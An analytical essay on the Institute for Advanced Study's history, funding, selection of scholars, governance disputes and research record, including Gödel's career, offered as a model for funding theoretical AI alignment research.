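# The Institute for Advanced Study as a model for theoretical research, and for AI alignment theory

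## What the Institute is and the idea behind it

The Institute for Advanced Study is a private centre for theoretical research in Princeton, New Jersey. Louis Bamberger, who had made a fortune from a department store, and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld founded it in 1930 on the advice of Abraham Flexner, a former schoolteacher who became its first director. It gives no degrees and lets its scholars choose their own questions. Albert Einstein was one of its first professors and stayed until his death in 1955. The Institute has always been separate from neighbouring Princeton University, though people often confuse the two.

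The Institute has two kinds of researcher, permanent faculty and members. The permanent faculty are professors who hold their posts until retirement, with no classes to teach and no set output. Members have the same freedom but stay for a limited time, from one term to a few years. They are chosen by the Institute's divisions, which are called schools, such as the School of Mathematics. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Faculty and Members 2025–2026* (2025) lists four schools and gives the yearly intake as about 250 researchers; gifts, grants and an endowment pay for them.

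### A medical school that turned into an institute

The idea of a dental school came from Felix Fuld, Caroline's husband and Louis's business partner, according to Beatrice Stern's *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study, 1930-1950*, which she wrote from the Institute's own files. Neither Caroline nor Louis liked it, though a familiar account of the founding says the Bambergers planned a dental school until Flexner talked them out of it. After Fuld died in January 1929, Caroline and Louis settled on a medical school in or near Newark, where their store stood. They believed that existing medical schools discriminated against Jews, and they wanted theirs to favour Jewish staff and students.

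That September they completed the sale of the store to R. H. Macy and Company, about six weeks before the stock market crashed. Two advisers, an accountant and a lawyer, then asked around about whether a medical school was feasible, and people kept mentioning Flexner. His 1910 report was the standard indictment of American medical education. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Abraham Flexner*, he visited 155 schools for the report and recommended closing 120. Later, at one of the Rockefeller foundations, he managed close to $50 million for the schools that remained.

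When the advisers visited Flexner in December 1929, he told them the plan was bad. Newark had no university and no suitable hospital, New York's medical schools were too near, and he opposed choosing staff or students by religion. But he had the proofs of a book on universities on his desk. He asked his visitors whether they had ever dreamed a dream, and one of them took a chapter away with him.

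Flexner at first wanted a university for graduate students only. He had been looking for someone to pay for one since 1922, preferably by converting Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. In January 1930 the siblings agreed to a new one in New Jersey and wrote it into their wills. By April, as the economy worsened, they would commit no more than $5 million to begin with. Flexner had once estimated that a full graduate university with a medical school would cost $50 million. He cut the plan down to a small institute, which the founders incorporated that May. They supplied the whole founding sum in shares, bonds and cash, with no government or foundation money. The Institute was small partly because Flexner liked small institutions and partly because of the Depression, though admirers tend to attribute its size to principle alone.

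Flexner originally meant the Institute's scholars to keep some contact with students. Stern found a 1922 memorandum in which he doubted research institutes because relatively few people are happy and effective doing nothing but research. The founders' charter provided for training students up to the doctorate and beyond. In his 1931 plan for the trustees, Flexner described something halfway between a university and a research institute, and thought a professor would gain from spending an hour or two a week on some larger theme with a few good students. This would have given researchers a small but regular source of questions and corrections from outside their own thinking.

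Flexner believed that if he brought first-rate scholars together and left them alone, something would happen. Several people who read his drafts thought this was not enough. The historian Charles Beard replied that the result might be intellectual death, as it had been in many comfortable monasteries. Arnold Toynbee, also a historian, suggested that scholars should alternate between the Institute and active life. Failing that, he thought those with no teaching should at least have to write, because he had seen Oxford scholars in that position grow so self-critical that they produced nothing. Richard Feynman and Richard Hamming later made this criticism famous, but it predates the Institute's first appointment.

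### Mathematics, Princeton and the first professors

Almost nobody advised Flexner to start with mathematics. The three academic trustees he consulted all wanted the humanities first. Beard told him to "chuck mathematics and take economics", arguing that mathematics was the easy way out, a subject one could teach safely in Moscow, Berlin or Rome. Flexner also cared a good deal about economics, and compared the spreading slump to a plague that somebody ought to study while it lasted.

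He chose mathematics partly on principle, because it lay at the foundation of modern science, though he toned down that claim when Beard and the lawyer Felix Frankfurter attacked it. He also had practical reasons. A school of mathematics needed only a few people, a few rooms, books, blackboards and chalk, so it would leave most of the money uncommitted. On his travels, he also found that mathematicians agreed remarkably well about who the best mathematicians were, which helped him because he could not judge the work himself. He did not expect to find such agreement in any other subject.

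Princeton was chosen for similar reasons. The founders wanted the Institute to be in Newark, but when Flexner asked about forty scholars and educators for advice, none recommended it. Most told him to settle near a university and a good library. Princeton University had a library and one of the country's strongest mathematics departments, whose new building housed the Institute's mathematicians for their first years.

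It also had Oswald Veblen, who had wanted a place of this kind for longer than the Bambergers had. In 1924 he had pressed the Rockefeller circle to back an institute for mathematical research alone. As Stern reports it, Veblen argued that a young mathematician did good work, won a university post because of it, and then wore himself out teaching first- and second-year students until he lost the urge to do any more research. He added that universities took better care of laboratory scientists, because an idle laboratory was an obvious waste of money. His argument was narrower than Flexner's and harder to dispute, because he was asking for time and did not need a theory of where great discoveries come from to justify it.

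The division between permanent faculty and members goes back to advice from George Birkhoff of Harvard. He told Flexner to permanently hire one or two mathematicians of undisputed genius and to fill most of the other places with gifted younger people for a few years each. Flexner based his first school on this advice and offered Birkhoff a professorship. Birkhoff accepted, then changed his mind and stayed at Harvard.

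Einstein was easier to recruit. Flexner met him early in 1932 at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where Einstein was spending a second winter. Caltech had lost a large part of its promised endowment, and its head, Robert Millikan, had to raise new money for each visit and could not offer a permanent post, as Flexner could. The Institute announced Veblen and Einstein as its first professors that autumn. According to the Institute's *Mission & History*, Hermann Weyl, John von Neumann and James Alexander had joined them by the academic year 1933–34, along with more than twenty visitors.

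Flexner later wrote that the Institute owed Einstein, Weyl and von Neumann to Hitler. The dates support this only partly. Newspapers reported Einstein's appointment in October 1932, three months before Hitler became chancellor, and von Neumann was already a visiting professor at Princeton University. Weyl did leave his chair at Göttingen, then the most prestigious in mathematics, after the Nazis took power, but he had already sounded out his Princeton friends because he was worried about money. Still, it was clear by 1932 where Germany might be heading, and many younger refugees followed. A group of members who went through the Institute's archives in 2017 found that Flexner hesitated at first to take refugees and that Veblen, among others, pushed him to do it. The Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations helped. A new institute could copy the salaries and the quiet, but it couldn't count on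 being set up when many of Europe's best mathematicians need somewhere to go.

### Flexner's case for useless knowledge

Flexner first explained his reasoning to the general public when the Institute had been running for six years, in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner, 1939), an article for *Harper's* magazine. In it, he described a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who meant to spend his fortune on education in useful subjects. Flexner asked him who was the most useful worker in science, and Eastman said Marconi, the inventor of radio.

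Flexner answered that Marconi was inevitable. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetism by 1865, and Heinrich Hertz produced and detected the waves it predicted in 1887 and 1888. Neither had thought about practical uses. Marconi added only the last technical detail, mainly a receiving device that engineers soon abandoned. Flexner gave similar examples: the non-Euclidean geometry that relativity later required, the group theory behind modern spectroscopy, and the coloured dyes that covered the young Paul Ehrlich's desk and later became key to examining blood. He concluded that most discoveries that eventually benefited mankind came from people who wanted to satisfy their curiosity.

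If Maxwell did not see radio coming, nobody in an office could have seen it for him, so no administrator can direct work of this sort. A funder can instead find able people, pay them and leave them alone. Flexner granted that this would free "some harmless cranks" and waste some money. He thought the loss trivial, because the gains from bacteriology alone far exceeded everything wasted in developing it.

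But he also wrote that a poem or a mathematical truth needs no justification beyond itself, and he declined to defend the Institute by its practical results. This defence is separate from the argument that such research leads to inventions like the radio, and only the argument about inventions can be tested.

Flexner's argument has an obvious flaw, which is that he chose every example because it was a success. Funding free scholars is worthwhile if the chance that one of them makes a great discovery, multiplied by the discovery's value, exceeds both the cost of the scholar and what the same money would yield if spent another way. Flexner wrote a lot about the value and something about the cost, but he offered nothing about the chance. He didn't count the curious people who found nothing, or compare curious people with those who had a practical aim. Bacteriology doesn't provide this evidence,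 since he chose that field for its successes too.

His heroes also worked in conditions less like the Institute's than he implied. Hertz worked in Hermann von Helmholtz's laboratory in Berlin. Michael Faraday spent most of his life in the laboratory of the Royal Institution in London, where he had started as an assistant. Ehrlich was a first-semester student in an anatomy class, and his professor noticed what he was doing and let him continue. These people were free to follow their own questions, but they could find out from instruments, specimens, teachers or colleagues when they were wrong. Their careers are good evidence for letting researchers choose their problems, but no evidence for taking away the students and the apparatus.

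Some of the examples point the other way. The mathematicians who invented probability theory had a practical aim, which was to make sense of gambling. A French rayon manufacturer found a better way of spinning the fibre when his factory's water supply failed. Flexner himself conceded that difficulties in industry and in laboratories often stimulate theory. His main example was Louis Pasteur, who drew far-reaching theoretical conclusions from his work on the problems of vine-growers and brewers. Yet a page earlier, Flexner had listed Pasteur among the bacteriologists who could never have made their discoveries if the idea of use had entered their minds. The two statements contradict each other, and the concession is more historically accurate. In his plan of 1931, Flexner had already praised Pasteur for combining practice and theory.

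The claim about administrators is also too broad. Funders can steer some things, even though nobody could have ordered Maxwell to invent radio. Flexner chose the professors and the fields, including mathematics and, partly because of the Depression, economics. But he refused to tell the professors what to work on once they had arrived.

He was cheerful about the worry that Beard and Toynbee had raised, and said that "freedom brings not stagnation, but rather the danger of overwork". His evidence is a handful of anecdotes about visitors. A Harvard professor asked about his duties and learned that he had only opportunities. A mathematician ten years past his doctorate had fallen behind his subject, caught up in a year at Princeton, left with two papers in his head, and expected to need another such year in five or ten years. The remark about overwork came from the wife of an English member,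 who asked whether everybody worked until two in the morning. These stories show what a year off can do for somebody with a job to go back to, but they are little evidence of what a post for life would do.

The argument that remains is more modest than Flexner's article, but still useful. Funders are bad at guessing which theoretical work will matter, and letting able people pick their own problems is a sensible way to fund some work that nobody would have thought to commission. Flexner's examples cannot establish how much of this work to fund, or whether theorists are better off without students or experiments.

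### Why alignment researchers take an interest

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Much of the work is empirical: people train, test or inspect existing models. Conceptual alignment research relies more on argument, definition and proof than on experiment, and its branch called agent foundations seeks mathematical accounts of agency, goals and reasoning. *Agent Foundations*, an index on LessWrong, a discussion site popular in the field, lists near the top Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's essay "Embedded Agency", about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Another question in the field is how a system could justify trusting a more intelligent successor. It comes from the study of "tiling agents", which *Theory*, an overview of theoretical work in AI safety, describes as research on how an aligned system might modify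 itself into an unaligned one. Suppose that a system will rewrite its own program only if it can prove that the new version will keep the old goals. If the new version is more intelligent, the old one cannot check every decision in advance and has to trust its successor's reasoning in general. But if both reason from the same axioms, Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, prevents the old version from proving that whatever follows from those axioms is true.

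People with questions like this have good reason to look to Princeton. Their work needs little equipment and a lot of time, and nobody can honestly promise an answer by a given date, so it is awkward to fund through deliverables, which are results promised in advance to a funder or employer. One reason not to rely only on experiments with current models is that methods that work on today's systems may not work on more capable ones, as UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns. Its Alignment Project has brought total support for alignment research to £27 million and announced its first 60 grants, so funders have some money and can choose between paying for projects and paying for people. Flexner's second defence does not help with that choice, because he did not mind if the knowledge stayed useless, whereas alignment researchers want to use theirs, preferably before the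 systems it concerns arrive.

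## How the Institute pays for and chooses people it does not supervise

A funder who pays for people instead of projects gives up the usual means of control. Under a grant, a researcher describes a project, receives money for a few years and has to show results before asking for more. The Institute can leave its scholars alone because most of its money comes from an endowment, a fund that it invests and spends slowly, and this income doesn't depend on the scholars' recent results. The Institute's main remaining control is choosing whom to admit.

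### Living off an endowment

The Institute for Advanced Study's endowment was reportedly $784.7 million in 2020. A 4.5% spending rate would provide about $35 million a year. The Institute's *Spotlight 2020–21* gives a similar figure: 53% of the $64 million operating budget for the 2021 financial year, or about $34 million, came from the endowment.

By June 30, 2025, the fund had grown to $1.263 billion, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants*. The trustees set the spending rate every year as a percentage of the investments' market value. For the year to June 2025 they budgeted 4.84%, but the Institute spent 5.12%. The fund held $1.191 billion at the start of that year, and 5.12% of that is about $61 million, close to the amount the Institute withdrew.

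| The endowment, July 2024 to June 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| At the start | 1,191 |
| Investment return | +88 |
| New gifts | +46 |
| Withdrawn for spending | −62 |
| At the end | 1,263 |

An endowment lasts indefinitely only if it earns at least the spending rate plus inflation. The Institute's investments earned about 7.4% that year, and spending took a little over 5%. Without new gifts the fund would have grown by about 2%, roughly enough to keep up with inflation. So in an ordinary year the Institute can maintain its size on investment returns alone, but it needs donors to grow. It has been growing. Operating expenses rose from $76.0 million to $92.7 million in one year, and administration accounted for more than half of the increase.

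The withdrawal equaled about two-thirds of those expenses. Private donors gave $60.9 million, but $46.0 million of that went into the endowment, leaving about $15 million for other uses. Government grants added $5.3 million. Gifts and grants outside the endowment therefore came to about 22% of operating expenses, including about 6% from government. In the 2021 budget, private donors accounted for 31% and government for 10%. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because the 2021 percentages are shares of a budget and the 2025 ones come from audited accounts. But in both years the Institute got more than half of its money from the endowment and much of the rest from outside.

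Donors have also restricted about $815 million of the endowment, which consists of about 140 separate funds. Some restrictions only oblige the Institute to keep the original gift forever, while others limit what the income can pay for. In its 2025–26 booklet, for example, the Institute lists an archaeologist of Mongolia as its "Starr Foundation East Asian Studies Member". Donors can ensure that somebody at the Institute studies a particular subject, but they have no say in what that person concludes or when.

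For about 35 years the Institute did not have to ask outsiders for endowment money. That changed under Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who became its fourth director in 1966. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Report of the Director 1966-1976*, Kaysen called fund-raising the least congenial of his tasks. He added more than $8 million to the endowment, but total expenses grew by a factor of about two and a third over the same decade. The increase reflected both growth and inflation, as an official index of educational costs rose by a factor of almost 1.8.

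Permanent money helped one half of Kaysen's new social science programme outlast the other. The half that lasted studied social change. The Ford Foundation offered $1.5 million for it on condition that the Institute raise another $2 million, and a further $1 million gift paid for a professorship. This half became the School of Social Science, which still exists. The other half studied how people and small groups take in and use information, with topics ranging from the theory of choice to language learning and artificial intelligence. It had about 20 members between 1969 and 1976, funded by a grant from the Sloan Foundation. The work had stopped by the time Kaysen wrote his report, though he thought it fruitful and wanted to resume it if somebody would pay.

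The Institute spends about $325,000 a year per active scholar. This figure is its latest annual expenses divided by the 259 visiting scholars and 26 permanent faculty it counted for 2025–26, excluding 22 retired professors (Institute for Advanced Study, 2025). At a spending rate of 5%, covering that cost forever would take an endowment of about $6.5 million per person. Keeping one position filled all year costs more, because some visitors stay for only a term. But only about half of the spending goes through the four schools. Much of the rest pays for administration, libraries, housing and a dining hall, and a smaller institute in rented rooms could do without some of these.

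### Who gets in

The Institute had 27 permanent professors in 1973 and has 26 today. In Kaysen's time, the existing professors voted on each candidate for a new professorship. The director then advised the trustees on the candidate's scholarly value, on whether the field was large and important enough to attract excellent members, and on what peers outside the Institute thought. The trustees, most of whom were not academics, made the appointment.

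The professors and the director proposed candidates and also consulted people elsewhere. When Kaysen arrived, the School of Natural Sciences was close to collapse. Robert Oppenheimer, his predecessor as director, died early in 1967, and the astronomer Bengt Strömgren left for Denmark, so only two physicists remained, Freeman Dyson and Tullio Regge. They and Kaysen consulted leading physicists and decided that the school needed at least three or four more professors. Two of those they chose, Stephen Adler and Roger Dashen, had come as long-term members in 1966 and became professors in 1969. This gave the faculty roughly the closest thing the Institute has to a probation period, three years to watch them work before making them permanent.

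Members go through a simpler process. They apply during the academic year before they want to come, and each school's professors choose among them. The Institute for Advanced Study described an intake of about 250 from more than 1,500 applicants, or roughly one in six. That was an average of about 60 applications for each of the 25 professors at the time. The main criterion was whether the stay was likely to produce significant and original work. Unknown applicants were eligible if they showed outstanding promise, and an applicant's subject did not have to match any professor's.

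How long members stay depends a good deal on the field. Historians often come for a term or a year to write a book. The Institute's *Space for Discovery* (2026) mentions several mathematicians and social scientists with one-year memberships, and a black-hole physicist with a four-year one, from 2024 to 2028. The physicist is at an earlier stage of his career, and four years gives him time to start a project that might fail.

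The Institute asks for very little in return. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Call for Applications* (2025), for members in history, offers an office, libraries, subsidised meals and housing, some administrative help, and freedom from teaching and other university duties. The members' booklet lists each historian's planned work, such as a book about the women around Wagner or three volumes of medieval trade documents. A member can drop a plan for a better idea without breaking a promise.

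The Institute also did little to evaluate people's work afterwards. Kaysen wrote in 1976 that there was no "external judgment of the performance of either members or Faculty". Professors retired at 70, and most then kept working in the same office. Trustee committees did review the Institute as a whole. One spent more than six months on this in 1965, and another reported in 1976 that members still found the Institute excellent. But members' satisfaction is weak evidence of good research, particularly when they had no teaching to do during their stay.

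### Why so much depends on selection

A university department can notice a bad appointment when junior staff come up for tenure, students complain, or grant committees turn people down. These checks are often crude, and part of the Institute's purpose is to spare good researchers from them. But without them, the Institute has to do nearly all its quality control before a person arrives.

A poor choice of professor does much more harm than a poor choice of one-year member. If the Institute appoints the wrong professor at 45, and that person works until 70, it loses 25 years of one professorship. With a member, it loses one year. The professor will also help choose members throughout those 25 years, so one mistake can lead to others. The Institute has few chances to make up for a poor appointment. Kaysen's report lists about 13 new professors over ten years, not counting Kaysen himself or a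 historian whom the Institute shared with Princeton University.

Professors still face some informal pressure to keep working. They give seminars, publish papers and eat lunch with people who understand their work, and few would want to be known for having stopped. But this pressure depends on having colleagues who care about the work and can tell good from bad. The Institute gets such colleagues by choosing them, so how well the pressure works depends on how well it chose.

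The Institute also has to choose people by what they have already done. A 30-year-old who has proved one brilliant theorem may prove ten more or none, and a committee can't tell which from the theorem. Temporary posts handle this uncertainty much better than permanent ones, since the Institute can appoint many young people at once and lose little when one of them doesn't produce good work.

### The intellectual hotel

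Oppenheimer, who ran the Institute from 1947 to 1966, called it an "intellectual hotel". The description fits the members, who make up about nine-tenths of the active scholars and stay only temporarily.

The turnover limits the damage from bad choices and brings in problems that the permanent faculty would not have thought of. Members come from universities where they have taught students, refereed papers and argued with colleagues. Most go back, and the universities then judge them in the ordinary way, so the universities provide much of the supervision that the Institute doesn't. An institute that offered the same freedom to people with no other employer would be taking a bigger risk.

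Kaysen went further and described the members as the reason the Institute exists. In his account, the professors' job is to choose members, set a standard, and give younger researchers a year close to the masters of their field. He reminded the trustees that Flexner's central purpose had been the welfare of young researchers who had just finished their doctorates. Even so, the members have no part in running the Institute.

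Choosing members also lets the professors steer research without giving orders. In a special year, a school invites many people to work on a theme that already interests them, so they keep their individual freedom. Mathematics held special years on analysis, group theory and number theory between 1966 and 1971. In social science, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz organised one on symbolic anthropology, with about half the members chosen for their work on it. A funder who cares about a subject but dislikes deliverables can do a good deal to promote it this way.

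The trustees' committee of 1965 found that some members of the Institute felt isolated because they were young, shy or spoke little English, and that a few got less out of the year as a result. Kaysen blamed this partly on the Institute's zeal for protecting members' independence. The cafeteria was also so crowded that people had to give up their seats soon after eating. Kaysen took this seriously because people can discuss ideas over a long lunch that aren't ready for a seminar. The Institute opened a new dining hall in the early 1970s and began organising dinners, concerts and English conversation classes.

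Even so, useful meetings depend partly on luck. A donor brochure from the Institute for Advanced Study describes Gianmarco Caldini, a visiting graduate student in 2024 who was puzzled by a footnote in an old paper. In it, Frederick Almgren and William Browder had promised a proof that nobody could find. Caldini's landlady in Princeton introduced him to her neighbour, who turned out to be Browder. They found decades-old notes and, with the Institute professor Camillo De Lellis, produced a new proof. The brochure leaves out the students who had no such luck. Still, the story shows that Caldini needed, besides money and quiet, a particular person who knew what the footnote meant.

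### Flexner's fall

The selection system worked best in mathematics, where Flexner had found wide agreement on who was good. He then had to appoint people in subjects where he expected no such agreement.

Economics went badly. Flexner had hoped to hire people who would study the Depression, but the first professors in his School of Economics and Politics were a historian, a political scientist and an economist from the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. The humanities scholars were more distinguished, but at first they were a few specialists in fields such as Greek inscriptions, excavation and art history. It was hard to say which field to add next, and every appointment used money that another school could have had.

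In 1939 the professors revolted against Flexner, who had appointed two more economists without consulting them. The economists, Walter Stewart and Robert Warren, had worked largely in finance. Professors including Veblen and Einstein wanted a say in appointments and in the choice of the next director. Flexner resigned that year, and Frank Aydelotte, a trustee and the president of Swarthmore College, replaced him.

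The professors' complaint was reasonable. They had accepted posts for life in a place whose worth depended almost entirely on who else was there, and one man could change who was there without asking them. Flexner's record-keeping had probably made matters worse. He told the trustees in 1936 that institutions, like nations, are perhaps happiest without a history. Stern concluded that he avoided officially recording decisions he disliked, including some on salaries and retirement benefits, probably because he hoped to reverse them later.

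Flexner's side also has some merit. He had hired Einstein, Weyl and von Neumann without a faculty vote, when there was hardly any faculty, and nobody complained about the results. A director who wants to start a new subject can't leave the decision to professors of other subjects, who may not understand the candidates and have reasons to prefer spending the money on their own fields. The surviving papers may also favour his opponents. Stern found that somebody had removed papers from the files of both the School of Mathematics and the School of Economics and Politics before she started her research. Veblen had also taken papers from the early files to write Aydelotte a summary of Flexner's relations with the faculty, though Stern was able to see those papers.

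Aydelotte set up a formal procedure for appointing professors. In 1949 the Institute merged its separate school of economics with the humanities to form the School of Historical Studies. By 1965 the trustees' committee found that the Institute covered a much narrower range of subjects than Flexner had planned. Letting the professors choose had kept standards high in the fields they knew but had produced few new fields.

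### The Bellah affair

The trustees asked Kaysen to widen the Institute's range of subjects again, and social science was what he cared about most in the job. He started the programme with four visiting members in 1968–69. Geertz became its first professor in 1970, and no one on the faculty voted against him. Kaysen then backed Robert Bellah, a Berkeley sociologist who studied religion and Japanese culture, for a second professorship.

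The faculty voted against Bellah. Some reports gave the vote as 14 to 6, but Setton, Thompson and other professors, in *The Mail*, the letters column of Harvard's student newspaper, gave it as 13 against and 8 in favour, with 3 abstaining. Kaysen took the nomination to the trustees anyway, and they appointed Bellah in 1973. The quarrel reached the newspapers, and 17 of the 27 professors said publicly that they had lost confidence in the director.

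Kaysen's supporters thought the faculty was protecting its own fields. The trustees had decided on social science seven years earlier, and a group of mostly mathematicians, physicists and historians was now rejecting a sociologist whom the Institute's leading social scientist wanted. If professors can veto anyone whose subject they don't value, an institute will keep hiring in the subjects it already has. Kaysen believed that a director had to judge whether the faculty's standards were high and whether they had become narrow or rigid. He had a stake in the dispute, because he regarded the new school as one of his chief achievements and joined its faculty that year.

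The opponents replied that they objected to Bellah, whose published work they thought fell short of the Institute's standard. Kenneth Setton and five other professors of Historical Studies wrote a letter answering a Harvard social scientist who had blamed the mathematicians. They pointed out that historians cast five of the 13 votes against Bellah and made eight of the 17 declarations of no confidence. At the same meeting the faculty had voted 15 to 2 to support a strong programme in social science. Two of the six signatories, Setton and Morton White, had joined the faculty under Kaysen, so the opposition was not limited to professors who were there before he became director.

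These figures show that the mathematicians did not act alone, but not that the voters were well placed to judge Bellah. Eight of the people who voted against him were from outside Historical Studies, and most of those eight must have been mathematicians or natural scientists, since social science had hardly any professors yet. The resolution in favour of social science was easy to support because it didn't commit anyone to a particular person. Geertz's appointment is better evidence for the opponents, as it shows that the same faculty could accept a social scientist when it admired the work.

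Bellah declined the post for what Kaysen's report calls personal reasons. He later became one of the best-known sociologists in America and received the National Humanities Medal in 2000, which suggests that the harshest judgments of him were mistaken but doesn't settle whether he was the best choice in 1973. The trustees responded to the conflict with an inquiry known as the Dilworth Report, after the trustee J. Richardson Dilworth. An archive entry at the Institute for Advanced Study (1973) records a board memo about it from that April. A joint committee of trustees and professors then worked on how the Institute should be governed. Albert Hirschman, a Harvard economist, joined the School of Social Science in 1974, and Kaysen left the directorship in 1976.

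Kaysen thought the Institute's government had broken down mainly over permanent appointments, and that this had led professors to go directly to the trustees several times. He found Aydelotte's appointment procedure already failing when he arrived. There was little else as important to fight over, because the Institute had no classes to assign and no output to inspect.

It would have helped if the Institute had decided in advance how much weight to give the views of the school concerned and of the faculty as a whole, and when to rely on outside experts. But rules can't supply a shared standard for judging work. Two mathematicians who disagree about whether a proof works can usually go through it line by line until one of them concedes, but two scholars who disagree about whether a sociologist's account of religion is profound or empty have no such procedure. If neither persuades the other,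 a director or a board has to overrule somebody.

Peer selection therefore works best where peers already agree on what good work looks like. Even then, agreement can come from shared taste as well as sound judgment, so a committee that never disagrees may be hiring people who resemble its members. Peer selection is harder in a young field such as conceptual alignment research, where researchers still disagree about which results count as progress.

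## What free researchers at the Institute achieved

Admirers of the Institute usually first cite the prizes its scholars have won, above all the Fields Medal, which the International Mathematical Union awards every four years to up to four mathematicians aged 40 or under. *Three 2026 Fields Medalists Highlight IAS’ Unique Research Environment* (Hersh, 2026) reported that 49 of the 68 medallists so far have been affiliated with the Institute in some way, including three of the four who won in July 2026. In October 2025 the Institute for Advanced Study counted among its past and present scholars 37 Nobel laureates and 24 of the 28 winners of the Abel Prize, another leading award in mathematics.

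That is far too many to be luck, but the totals count all affiliations together, from permanent posts to stays of a single term, at any point in a career.

### What the prize counts include

None of the three 2026 Fields medalists who had spent time at the Institute was on its permanent faculty. Hong Wang was a postdoctoral researcher there after finishing her doctorate in 2019, and left for a job in Los Angeles in 2021, according to IHES (2026), the French mathematics institute where she now holds a post. Her best-known result, a proof with Joshua Zahl about how tightly one can pack needles that point in every direction, dates from 2025, according to Scientific American's *Four young mathematicians awarded the 2026 Fields Medals* (2026). Jacob Tsimerman, a professor in Toronto, came as a visiting professor to lead the special year of 2025–26, according to Princeton University (2026). John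 Pardon had been a visitor.

An older list from the Institute for Advanced Study (2014) gives dates for every medallist up to that year. It has 39 names, not counting Andrew Wiles, who was too old for the medal and received a silver plate instead.

| When the medallist first came to the Institute | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| After the year of the medal | 6 | Ahlfors, Serre, Milnor, Thompson, Margulis, Faltings |
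| In the year of the medal | 5 | Baker, Bombieri, Drinfeld, Bourgain, Hairer |
| In an earlier year | 28 | Everyone else |

Lars Ahlfors won the Fields Medal in 1936 and first came to the Institute in 1962, so the Institute can't have contributed much to his winning it. Martin Hairer spent the spring of 2014 there and received his medal that August, for work he had mostly finished before he arrived. Even some of the 28 had only a slight connection to the Institute. Andrei Okounkov, for example, stayed for one term, ten years before he won.

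Some researchers did prizewinning work at the Institute. Cédric Villani spent the spring of 2009 there while he and Clément Mouhot, who was in France, were proving a theorem about how waves in a plasma die away even without friction. Villani won the Fields Medal in 2010, partly for this proof.

The list is weakest as evidence for the value of permanent posts. Only ten of the 39 became professors at the Institute, six of them after winning. Jean Bourgain and Vladimir Voevodsky became professors in the year they won. Only Shing-Tung Yau and Edward Witten were appointed before the year they won, and Yau had finished his most celebrated proof by then.

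The Nobel count is even less closely tied to work done at the Institute. The Institute for Advanced Study (2012) named 33 laureates, including Einstein, who won for work he published in 1905, and the poet T. S. Eliot, who came for one term in 1948. Saul Perlmutter was a member in spring 2011 and shared the physics prize that autumn for observing exploding stars in the 1990s. Only the physicist Chen Ning Yang, in 1957, and the economist Eric Maskin, in 2007, had the Institute as their official affiliation when their prizes were announced. Maskin had done much of his prizewinning work in the 1970s.

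The medals aren't a fully independent check on the Institute's judgment, either. The International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medal* page lists the past prize committees. Hermann Weyl, by then retired from the Institute's faculty, chaired the committee that chose Kunihiko Kodaira in 1954, and he had earlier invited Kodaira to Princeton. From 1986 to 2010 every committee included at least one serving Institute professor. People from the same circle, with much the same taste, were therefore picking both the members and the medallists. This doesn't suggest favouritism, since a prize committee needs leading mathematicians and the Institute employs several.

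### The selection effect

The Institute's good record may be a selection effect, meaning that it chose people who would have done well anywhere. This explanation is more plausible for the Institute than for most institutions because it puts so much of its effort into choosing people.

David Nirenberg, the Institute's director, told Hersh that the record is not just the result of recruiting accomplished mathematicians. He credited the freedom and the shared campus, where scholars eat together and their children go to the same nursery school. He also described the Institute's posts as ways in which it "tries to see into the future". But if the Institute could identify future medallists, it would have many of them even if working there had no effect on them.

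Because stays at the Institute can be short, a large share of medallists could have spent time there even if none of them had benefited. For example, if every future medallist had a one-in-ten chance (an invented figure) of spending time there in each of the 13 years between doctorate and medal, about 75% would have been there at least once, which is close to the real share.

The share of members who have won a Fields Medal doesn't help much either. It is well under 1%, since the Institute for Advanced Study's *All Scholars* page mentions more than eight thousand members over the years, but many of them were historians or physicists, and very few people anywhere win the medal.

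To judge how much credit the Institute deserves, one would need to know what its scholars would have done elsewhere. The closest evidence is probably the record of people it almost admitted. One of its schools could draw lots among applicants near the cut-off, then compare the winners' work with the losers' ten years later. If that isn't possible, one could compare members with people who turned down an offer for family reasons. Either comparison would have to include everyone who produced nothing, and the judges shouldn't know which authors had been at the Institute. The results would mostly apply to stays of a year or so, because the Institute appoints far too few professors to study them this way.

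Individual cases can't replace such a comparison, but their dates alone can show that some results shouldn't be credited to the Institute. The cases also give some idea of which of its features the researchers used.

### Kurt Gödel

Gödel published his most famous work, the incompleteness theorems, in Vienna in 1931, before he first came to Princeton. He showed that for any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and whose proofs a machine could check, there is a statement about whole numbers that one can neither prove nor refute from those axioms, and that one can't use the axioms to prove their own consistency.

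Kurt Gödel first came to the Institute as a member in 1933–34, settled in Princeton in 1940 and became a professor in 1953. His main result from the early part of this period concerns the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's conjecture that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Within standard set theory, Gödel built a restricted universe containing only the sets that can be defined, stage by stage, from earlier ones. Both the usual axioms and the continuum hypothesis hold in this universe. So if the usual axioms are free of contradiction, nobody can use them to disprove the hypothesis.

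The Institute deserves part of the credit for this. Gödel told von Neumann about the first half of the argument on a visit to Princeton in 1935. He found the decisive step in Vienna in the summer of 1937 and worked out the details in lectures at the Institute in the autumn of 1938. His position in Vienna carried no salary, and a breakdown had cut short the 1935 visit. The Institute gave him money and an expert listener, and kept inviting him back.

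In 1949 Gödel published a solution of Einstein's equations for gravity in which all the matter in the universe rotates. A traveller who went far enough and fast enough in such a universe could arrive in their own past. Gödel said that the idea came from his interest in Kant's philosophy of time, but he and Einstein walked home together most days, and those walks probably influenced him too.

After that he published less and less, and his last new paper appeared in 1958. He kept working, mostly on philosophy but also on whether new axioms could settle how many points a line has. In 1970 he circulated an argument that they could, but withdrew it after other logicians found a mistake. He died in 1978, having produced nothing comparable to his earlier work in about twenty years of nearly complete freedom. His health was poor for much of this time, and nobody knows whether students or a livelier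 group of logicians would have helped.

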